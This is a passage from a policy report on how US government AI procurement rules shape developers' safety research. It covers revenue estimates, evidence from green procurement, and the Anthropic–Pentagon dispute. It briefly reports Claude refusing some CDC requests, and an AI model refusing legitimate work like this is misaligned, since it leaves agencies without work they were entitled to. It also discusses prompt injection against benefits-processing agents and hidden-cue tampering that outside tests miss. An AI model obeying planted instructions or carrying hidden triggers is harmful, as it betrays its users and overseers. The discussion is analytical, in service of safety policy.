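Competitors also help enforce purchasing requirements. A company that loses a federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office, for example by arguing that the winner did not meet a condition. A prompt protest normally stops work on the contract until the office decides, which can take up to 100 days. In the 2024 fiscal year, the office upheld 16% of the protests it decided on their merits. Protesters got some relief about half the time, counting cases in which the agency gave way before a decision. In the imagined purchase, bidder A would have a strong reason to check whether B's evaluation report was real, at no cost to the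 government.

Protests can also weaken a condition. Before the bid deadline, B could argue that the agency had no need for the evaluation and was shutting out competition. 100 days is a long time when a developer may release a new model every two months, so agencies may avoid conditions that bidders are likely to protest.

A bid protest works poorly if the standard is secret. Under the June order, officials use a classified benchmark to decide which models need special handling. Tillipman warns that a losing bidder could challenge the published terms of a purchase but perhaps not the hidden test behind them. Tillipman proposes publishing the method and the standard, which would show developers what they had to achieve. Accredited outside assessors would do much of the testing, and only the test questions and the details of threats would stay secret.

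Agencies can also usually exempt themselves from these requirements. Under OMB's memo on AI use, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice, such as testing before deployment, if it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical operations. Section 508 allows exceptions when compliance would be an undue burden or no product on the market complies. The Defense Department can waive CMMC for a particular purchase.

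Purchasing rules need to allow some waivers, since an agency may urgently need a new model to repair its software during a cyberattack. But officials are most tempted to grant a waiver when the best product fails the requirement, which is also when enforcing the requirement would do most to change a developer's plans. If developers expect the government to waive the requirement for any model it badly wants, the strongest developers have little reason to comply. A public waiver that names the missing test and expires after a few months would meet the emergency and still give the developer a reason to finish the work.

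## How far can public purchasing move developers?

Federal purchases probably account for less than 1% of the revenue of a leading AI developer such as OpenAI. That is enough to make the developer pay for tests, but too little to make it accept a condition that would noticeably reduce its other sales. A purchasing requirement can have a larger effect if private customers adopt it too, or if the government promises to buy something that developers have not yet invented.

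### What the government pays

The federal government pays very little for AI. GSA negotiates prices for all agencies at once through a programme called OneGov. Under OneGov, Google charges $0.47 per agency for Gemini for Government, so it would earn $470 if 1,000 agencies took the offer. The offer now runs until 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer discounts through the US General Services Administration (GSA), but neither deal obliges agencies to buy anything. OpenAI charged $1 per agency until the end of September 2026. Its new deal halves the price of tokens, the units of text by which developers bill for use, and waives a monthly fee of $15 per user (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic now offers 40% off tokens (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with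 Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50bn at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. Public figures don't show how much of this comes from governments, but the waived fee and an earlier defence contract give a rough idea.

| Measure | Calculation | Amount | Share of $50bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for government employees who already had access in September | 1m × $15 × 12 | $180m a year | 0.36% |
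| Fee for all federal employees | 3.5m × $15 × 12 | $630m a year | 1.3% |
| Fee for everyone the new deal could reach, including state and local staff | 23m × $15 × 12 | $4.1bn a year | 8.3% |
| Defence Department contract of mid-2025 | Maximum value | $200m in total | 0.4%, if spent in one year |

The first three rows show what the fee would be worth if OpenAI collected it, and they leave out spending on tokens. Heavy token use could raise federal sales, but for those sales to reach 5% of OpenAI's revenue, a million employees would each have to use about $208 of tokens a month at the discounted price. GSA says OneGov has saved $1.4bn on AI tools from all suppliers. Agencies paid almost nothing for many of these tools, so that figure roughly reflects their list price. Even if OpenAI had supplied them all, $1.4bn would be only 2.8% of its annual revenue.

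Suppose OpenAI's federal business were worth $380m a year, the sum of the first and last rows. To keep it, the company would willingly pay $4.5m a year for six evaluations at $750,000 each. It might also pay for research. If half of the $380m were profit, a research programme that raised the chance of passing by 30 percentage points would be worth $57m, slightly more than the $50m it cost in the earlier example. But if the condition made the commercial product worse and cost the company 1% of its revenue, the company would do better to give up the government's business, because it would be losing $500m in sales to keep $380m.

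The discounts suggest that developers value government customers for more than the immediate revenue. They may hope that agencies will pay full price later, or that other customers will trust a product the government uses. Either hope gives the government some extra bargaining power. But cheap tools weaken that power by making agencies dependent, and Wilkinson reports that agencies are already struggling with their reliance on promotional prices.

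Smaller governments have even less power on their own. Emily Royall led AI evaluation for the city of San Antonio, which ran nearly 30 trials of new technologies over seven years. In *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025), she writes that the city added AI requirements to its purchases but lacked the market leverage to make them work. She proposes that many governments buy through one contract with shared performance standards, as they already do for products from staplers to cloud services. State and local staff make up most of the 23 million people OpenAI's deal could reach (see table), so a condition shared by all their employers would put far more revenue at stake than a federal one.

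### When private buyers follow

Private customers may copy a government's condition because they cannot test a frontier model themselves. A bank could ask whether a model had passed the federal evaluation, much as large buyers outside government began asking for the Section 508 accessibility form. Suppose a developer gets 40% of its revenue from large companies, and those that account for a tenth of that revenue adopt the condition. Another 4% of the developer's revenue would then depend on passing the evaluation, about five times the federal share estimated above.

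The best evidence that private buyers follow public ones comes from green building. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a private certification scheme that gives buildings points for features such as energy efficiency. The rules did not apply to private developers, so any increase in private LEED buildings would be a spillover.

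Cities that adopt such rules tend to be larger, richer and greener than others. To account for this, Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 of them with 180 cities of similar size where Toyota Priuses made up a similar share of cars. From 2001 to 2008, private developers in the adopting cities registered about 30% more buildings for LEED than those in the matched cities. In 80 neighbouring cities without such a rule, private registrations were 12% higher than in their own matched group.

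The result in the neighbouring cities cannot come from local officials giving green projects faster permits. The evidence there is also stronger, because when Simcoe and Toffel compared trends before and after the rules took effect, the increase was statistically significant in the neighbouring cities but not in the adopting cities.

The rules probably worked by breaking a deadlock. Architects and builders had little reason to learn the standard until property developers wanted green buildings, and developers hesitated to order them until enough people knew how to build them. City contracts gave the experts their first customers. The number of professionals with a LEED qualification rose by about 22% in cities that adopted the rules and 10% in neighbouring ones. Further tests suggested that more experts led to more green buildings, and that more green buildings led to more experts.

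AI evaluation may be in a similar deadlock. Evaluators hesitate to hire staff and build secure facilities without steady customers, and developers have few experienced evaluators to choose from. Government contracts that required outside evaluations would give evaluators regular work, and private buyers could then use the same evaluators. This could happen even if government sales were a small share of a developer's revenue, because the evaluations they required could still be a large share of an evaluator's business.

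The rest of the comparison is less encouraging. Government paid for 26% of maintenance and repair construction in the United States, and Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result to markets where the government's share is small. Green buildings also earned their owners 3% to 5% more rent, while a bank gains much less from knowing that its chatbot cannot help a stranger make a weapon. Private buyers are therefore more likely to copy government conditions that protect them, such as tests for leaks of customer data, than conditions that protect the public.

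### Does government demand lead to new research?

Private developers in California adopted a standard that already existed. To change AI research, a purchasing requirement has to make companies develop something new, and the evidence on whether purchasing requirements do this is mixed.

Krieger and Zipperer (2022), in *Does green public procurement trigger environmental innovations?*, linked surveys of 6,373 German firms to records of public contracts. They counted a contract as green if officials had used environmental criteria, such as emissions or energy use, to choose the winner. They compared firms that had won a green contract in the past three years with firms that had not, controlling for lasting differences between firms that ever won one and firms that never did.

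Winning a green contract raised the chance that a firm introduced a more environmentally friendly product by 20 percentage points; the average chance across the sample was 35%. Contracts without green criteria had no such effect. Firms that would win green contracts later were no more innovative beforehand, which suggests that officials weren't just picking the greenest firms. But only 94 firms ever won a green contract, and about 36 of the 7,224 survey responses followed a recent win, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 38 percentage points.

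Krieger and Zipperer found an effect of 25 points for small and medium-sized firms and no significant effect for larger ones. They suggest that smaller firms depend more on each public contract. If so, a frontier developer with $50bn in revenue would be least likely to respond, but a ten-person company that builds software for benefits offices might respond strongly. The survey counted a product as an innovation if it was new to the firm, even if competitors already sold it, so some of the 20 points may reflect firms catching up without doing any new research.

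Slavtchev and Wiederhold, in *Does the Technological Content of Government Demand Matter for Private R&D?*, measured private research spending directly, using data on US states from 1999 to 2009. They found that each dollar of federal purchasing that moved from low-tech to high-tech industries led to another 21 cents of private research and development. To check that private research wasn't attracting the federal purchases, they used changes in which states had senators on the committee that allocates federal money. These changes altered what the government bought in a state for reasons unrelated to local research.

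For AI safety, the subject of the extra research matters more than the amount. If the government buys more AI with no safety condition, developers may well do more research, but most of it will probably go into making models more capable. The 21 cents is an average over every kind of high-tech research, so it doesn't show how much would go to safety.

Belenzon and Cioaca (2021), in *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, offer a more hopeful result for large companies. They matched federal contracts to 4,520 listed American firms from 1980 to 2015, and used changes in agency budgets and the end of the Cold War to separate the effect of the contracts from other reasons a firm might do more research. When a firm received $10m more in government R&D contracts, it spent another $4.7m of its own money on R&D. Its scientists published 3% more papers, though it obtained no more patents.

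They explain the extra spending by what they call guaranteed demand. A company that does well in a government research contract can often expect a much larger production contract without having to compete for it. The average contractor received $18m a year in R&D contracts and $93m in later purchases. In 2021, for example, NASA chose SpaceX alone to continue developing a lunar lander. Blue Origin, a losing rival, offered to cover up to $2bn of the cost if NASA let it back into the competition, because the later sales were worth that much to it.

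This finding fits safety research better than the German study does. The extra papers tended to be ones rivals could use and the firm did not turn into patents of its own, so the market gave it little reason to pay for them, as is the case with much safety research. A later version, *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2025), finds that the effect was concentrated in large firms that both do research and make the product, which describes frontier developers well.

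But the companies in this study responded to research contracts with the prospect of large sales afterwards. The OneGov deals offer neither, because agencies buy existing products and promise no minimum spending. The 2025 version also finds that the effect has weakened as the government increasingly separated research contracts from later purchases. To get the same response from AI developers, a government would have to pay for safety research and make a believable promise to buy the result.

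### Promising to buy a product that does not exist

In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to buy a product that nobody yet makes, at a set price or in a set quantity, if someone develops it to a specified standard. The buyer pays only if the product meets that standard, so the developer bears the cost of failure.

Promises to buy a future product have worked best when the buyer could measure what it wanted. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5bn to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and independent experts judged whether each vaccine met a specification written in advance. But companies were already close to finishing suitable vaccines, so the promise probably did more to expand production than to start new research.

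Krieger and Zipperer describe a Norwegian ferry contract that is closer to what AI safety would need. In 2010 Norway's transport ministry offered a ten-year contract to run a car ferry, which required the vessel to use at least 15% to 20% less energy than the existing diesel one. Bidders got up to 60 points for price and most of the other 40 for low energy use and emissions, so they had a reason to exceed the minimum. The contract led to the world's first large, fully electric ferry, and its builder had received 53 more orders by 2018.

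*Procuring Innovation* (Price, 2015) recounts an older case of a demanding standard. In 1958, the start-up Fairchild Semiconductor agreed to supply transistors for Minuteman missiles. The transistors had to be hundreds of times more reliable than the best then available, but Fairchild's kept failing because even a light tap from a pencil could knock loose specks of metal inside them. Fairchild solved the problem with a protective layer of oxide, which later became a standard part of making computer chips.

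Suppose a government wants an AI agent that can read claimants' files without obeying hidden instructions that a fraudster has planted in them. A commitment would need at least the following:

1. **A measurable target.** Attacks might have to succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts. The agent would also have to complete at least 95% of ordinary tasks, or a developer could pass with an agent that refused to read anything.
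2. **A test that is hard to game.** If 3,000 random attacks all fail, evaluators can be 95% confident that the success rate for attacks of that kind is below 1 in 1,000. But 3,000 copies of one trick would show very little, so the contract should specify how much time, money and access the attackers get, and let them invent new attacks.
3. **An independent judge.** The officials who want to use the agent should not decide whether it passes, because they may be in a hurry to have it.
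4. **Enough money.** The promised profit, multiplied by the chance of success, has to exceed the cost of the research.
5. **A binding promise.** American agencies generally cannot commit money that Congress has not provided, so Congress would have to fund the promise or authorise it in advance. Contractors that paid early for CMMC certification have good reason to distrust anything weaker.
6. **Room for new models.** The commitment should cover any version that passes over several years, since a promise to buy one particular model would soon be worthless.

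Suppose the research costs $200m and has a 25% chance of success. The developer then needs a profit of more than $800m if it succeeds. If half of each sale is profit, the government has to promise $1.6bn of purchases, or $320m a year for five years. At $180 per employee a year, that would cover about 1.8 million people, roughly half of all federal employees. If a rival had the same independent chance of success and the two would split the sales, the total profit on offer would have to rise to about $914m. (All these figures are invented except the fee and the number of employees.)

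The calculation includes only money that the developer would not otherwise get. If agencies would still buy its ordinary agent after the research failed, success would earn the developer much less than $800m extra. To raise that amount, the government would have to pay more for the safer agent or stop buying the ordinary one. A threat to stop buying would be hard to believe, since agencies already have cheap access to ordinary models until the end of 2028.

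A government could also pay more for better results, for example by raising the price if attacks succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts. Krieger and Rainville's *The effects of public procurement requirements and voluntary standards on environmental product innovation* argues that rigid thresholds and flexible benchmarks in public contracts have opposite effects on innovation. A sliding price would keep a minimum standard while rewarding developers for exceeding it.

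The hidden-instructions example suits a purchase commitment because evaluators can count successful attacks. But private customers also want this protection, so developers would probably do much of the research anyway. A commitment would add more for a property that the market neglects, such as the absence of hidden goals, but nobody can yet measure that well enough to write it into a contract. For such problems, the government would do better to fund the research directly and wait to make a purchase commitment until a reliable test exists.

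### Government versions, internal models and suppliers who leave

A developer can meet a government's condition with a special version and leave its other products unchanged. Google sells Gemini for Government and Anthropic sells Claude for Government, although a separate name may mean only separate servers and contract terms. Some government versions do behave differently, and they can have looser safeguards than the public ones. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies. These models refuse less often when they work with classified material.

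One product is often cheaper to maintain than two, which is the usual reason to expect government standards to spread to commercial products. But developers can adapt an existing model with further training or different filters for a small fraction of the cost of building it. Suppose a separate version costs $20m a year to maintain. A developer will build one if using a safety measure everywhere would annoy commercial customers and lose it $500m in sales, but not if it would lose only $5m. The stricter filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 blocked more harmless programming requests, and a developer might prefer to confine a measure like that to one customer.

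Conditions on how a developer trains the underlying model are harder to confine to the government's version, because training a second frontier model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A government that wants to change the commercial version should therefore ask for properties that come from the main training run, or require evidence about the commercial version as well. American agencies might need a statute to require that evidence, since they would be setting terms for a product they weren't buying.

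Even a separate version for public buyers can change what a developer researches. Once the developer has worked out how to make an agent ignore hidden instructions, it can use the method in other products at little extra cost. The commercial version may later get the same protection if customers ask for it.

A purchasing condition on products doesn't cover models that a developer never sells to the government. These include the strongest internal models, which may be helping to build their successors, and open-weight models from companies with no federal business. The government could buy only from developers that let outsiders evaluate their internal models. But a developer might well refuse, because it would risk less than 1% of its revenue, while complying would change how it does its most valuable work.

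Some suppliers will stop bidding if conditions become too expensive to meet. Krieger and Zipperer cite a study in which environmental criteria reduced the number of companies bidding for bus contracts, though a study of Swedish cleaning contracts found no consistent effect. Departures can also make a condition look more successful than it is. If only developers that already test carefully stay, every model the government buys will meet the condition, even though no developer has changed its research.

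Agencies also seem reluctant to give up a leading model. GSA signed its October 2026 deal with Anthropic while the company was still in a legal battle with the Pentagon. A government can strengthen its bargaining position by helping several developers meet a purchasing condition. If two good models already meet it, the government can let a third supplier leave and still have good models to use.

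## What happens when the buyer wants something other than safety?

Officials who can require a supplier to add a safeguard can also require it to remove one. In 2026 the US government wrote some testing rights into its contracts, but it also demanded AI with fewer limits on use. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to cut the company off from all federal business.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

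American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200m. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means to enforce these limits. Judge Rita Lin set out these facts as undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

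In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new term that would let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. This made accepting the term a condition of eligibility, and Anthropic could not meet it without giving up its limits.

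On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the department would either label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments that relied on it had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designations followed within days, under two statutes. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated for the department and written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very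 close" to a deal. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### The case for each side

Hegseth's main argument was that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Congress and the courts limit what the military may do, and voters can remove a president who abuses its power but not the head of a software company. If every supplier added its own limits, soldiers would have to follow several sets of private rules. A commander under attack cannot reasonably wait for a supplier's permission, but Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

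The government also argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic, which might secretly alter a future model to reflect its own moral judgements. Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that the department would be running a "black box" made by a hostile supplier. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had already questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. In 2025 Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), so a supplier's restrictions had already interfered with government work.

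Amodei accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

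Anthropic also answered the argument about trust, saying that it cannot alter a model or shut it down once the model is running on the department's systems, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Both main arguments can be right. An elected government should decide how to fight, and a company should be free not to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. The usual solution is for the government to buy from someone else. It is harder to say whether the government may also punish the company that refused.

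The fear of a tampered model has some basis, because outside tests are poor at finding behaviour that only a particular cue triggers. But the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the same fear would apply to suppliers that accepted the department's terms, unless Anthropic's conduct gave officials special reason to expect sabotage.

### Two courts, two answers

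Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department had used two statutes.

| Government action | What it did | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| President's order, 27 February | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | Unlawful (California, 27 August) |
| Hegseth's order to contractors, 27 February | Told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic | Unlawful (California, 27 August) |
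| Designation under a law on national security systems | Excluded Anthropic from supplying those systems | Unlawful (California, 27 August) |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Excluded Claude from the department's supply chain | Lawful, by two votes to one (Washington, 25 September) |

Lin blocked the first three actions provisionally in March and ruled against them in August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had not given the company a chance to respond first. The law on national security systems deals with the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage them, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was one. Michael had written the supporting memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and nothing in the record showed that officials had considered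 milder measures.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court took a different view of the remaining designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had stayed within his authority. Weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On free speech, the majority found that the designation resulted from the company's refusal of contract terms, not its speech, as reflected in the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

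Both rulings can stand because the courts applied different statutes, but the courts disagree about why the government acted. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against the California ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the other case, and former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

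CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the Washington ruling leaves other companies less sure what could make them a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although the record of Congress's debates suggests that Congress had other threats in mind.

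Even a complete victory in court would not get Anthropic its contract back. Lin's orders let the department choose another supplier, and Vincent (2026) reported in September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the department was about to do so for all its classified work. The "any lawful use" term would also remain in place. Courts may stop a government from punishing a developer for its safeguards, but they will not normally make the government buy a product that has them.

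### Billions of dollars at stake

Federal sales are probably less than 1% of a leading developer's revenue, but Hegseth's order to contractors put much more revenue at risk. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that full enforcement could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had asked the company what the government's actions meant for them. Anthropic had a reason to make the harm look large, but the government did not rebut the estimate.

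A government can therefore put far more pressure on a developer by restricting whom its contractors may deal with than by withholding its own business. Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a restriction. Another administration with that authority could shut out developers that skip safety tests, and supporters of that policy would face the same objections about fairness and free speech.

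Tillipman suggests that the dispute helps explain why other developers so quickly welcomed the voluntary review in the June order, though they also wanted a say in its terms. A developer afraid of losing government business may agree to more testing, but also to removing a safeguard.

### "Must not refuse"

GSA tried to write a similar demand into civilian contracts. A draft of its AI clause required suppliers to license their systems for "all lawful purposes" and provided that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of its maker's discretionary policies. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that this would force companies to disable any safety guardrail that blocked a government request. It also argued that "lawful" was a weak limit, because governments interpret surveillance laws loosely.

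If a developer forbids its model to explain how to make a virus spread more easily, the model may refuse even when an official asks. That refusal would help the model pass a safeguards test, but it would breach the draft clause. A developer that wanted both a good safety result and the contract would need a separate government version.

GSA had a reasonable concern, since disease researchers need some answers that the public should not get. But a narrower contract term could have addressed it. The supplier could list what its model refuses and loosen those restrictions for trained staff who need the answers. Developers would then have a reason to study how to tell legitimate requests from dangerous ones, which is useful safety research.

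GSA cut the clause back heavily before issuing the final version, but it is less clear whether any part of the refusal term survived. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which had opposed the term alongside EFF, told Will that the "really scaled-back version" would do much less harm. That suggests the term did not survive in full.

### The "unbiased AI" rules

In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". A model should be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. The order's main example of ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion. OMB then issued a memo on applying the principles, and the Department of Energy issued a letter that turned them into its AI clause. A supplier that does not comply with the clause can lose the contract.

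The first principle overlaps with safety. A government that paid more for models that admit uncertainty would give developers a reason to work on calibration. The second is much harder to test, because people disagree about which answers are neutral. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that an association of government contractors said its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality. A supplier might have to promise something it cannot measure, and then face a claim that the promise was false.

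GSA removed most mentions of the principles from its final clause. Suppliers must instead use "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. They must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles if asked, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of EFF told Will that she did not know exactly what this phrase meant. Developers don't know either, so they cannot tell what research would help them pass such a test. They may do better to find out which answers current officials dislike and change those.

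### Conduct, and a standard nobody can see

Within days of the June order, Trump issued a national security memorandum known as NSPM-11. According to Tillipman, it directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies, including contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. A developer could therefore lose a contract over its conduct elsewhere even if its model passed every test. Agencies could use the same approach to promote safety, for example by ending contracts with companies that repeatedly release models without testing them.

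Under the June order, the director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order gives nobody a legal right to challenge a decision. Developers cannot aim their research at the benchmark because they cannot see it, and the same problem arose with the June directive against Fable 5.

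The label marks a dangerous capability and does not certify that a model is safe. But the order also tells officials to help agencies and operators of critical infrastructure get useful cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. The label might therefore deter buyers or attract new ones. If it attracts them, it rewards developers for stronger cyber capabilities, whether or not they have improved their safeguards.

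All these rules can also change quickly without a vote in Congress. The draft June order gave the government 90 days of access to a new model. The White House cancelled the signing ceremony after phone calls that reportedly came from technology leaders, including its former AI adviser David Sacks. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version that gave the government 30 days. GSA suspended Claude on its AI platform the day of the president's February order, then signed a new deal with Anthropic in October.

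Research takes time to pay off, so a developer has to guess how officials will treat it later. Suppose, using invented figures, that a $50m programme on safeguards would earn a developer an extra $90m if officials rewarded safeguards, but cost it $90m in lost earnings if they penalised them. To expect to break even, the developer would have to be at least 78% sure that officials would reward safeguards. If the worst outcome were merely no reward, it would need to be only 56% sure. A rule against penalising safeguards could therefore encourage research even without a guarantee that the government would pay for them.

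### Which protections would have helped?

Tillipman's proposal to publish the standard but keep the test questions secret would help most with the "unbiased AI" rules and the NSA's benchmark. It would have done little to help Anthropic in its dispute with the Defense Department, because the company already understood the "any lawful use" term and refused it.

The accredited outside testers in the same proposal could have checked Amodei's claim that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, which would have given both sides some evidence to discuss. They could also have looked for signs of tampering in each new version, though current methods might miss a well-hidden change. Testers with security clearances could give a second opinion on the NSA's decisions. The testers could also assess neutrality by measuring whether a model treats similar questions from the left and the right alike,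 but somebody would still have to decide which questions are similar.

A right to contest a decision before it takes effect would have changed the Anthropic case more. The department gave the company 30 days to appeal, but only after the designation was in force. If officials had heard the company first, they would have learned that it could not switch off a model during an operation. The government had claimed that it could, but later stopped relying on that claim in court. Officials might still have said that they did not trust the company. An exception for emergencies would be necessary, but officials could easily use it so often that the right would rarely apply. Morse notes that the Washington court upheld the immediate exclusion on urgent national security grounds.

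Limits set by statute would do the most. If Congress banned lethal autonomous weapons and the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "all lawful uses" would exclude both, which would remove most of what Anthropic and the department disagreed about. Elected representatives would then be setting the limits, which would also meet Hegseth's main objection. Congress could separately require purchasing conditions to cover only the product and its use, not the supplier's opinions. This would protect Anthropic's public criticism and narrow what agencies could do under NSPM-11.

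But Congress could also pass a statute forbidding suppliers from placing any limits on government use, and a later president could not undo it by executive order.
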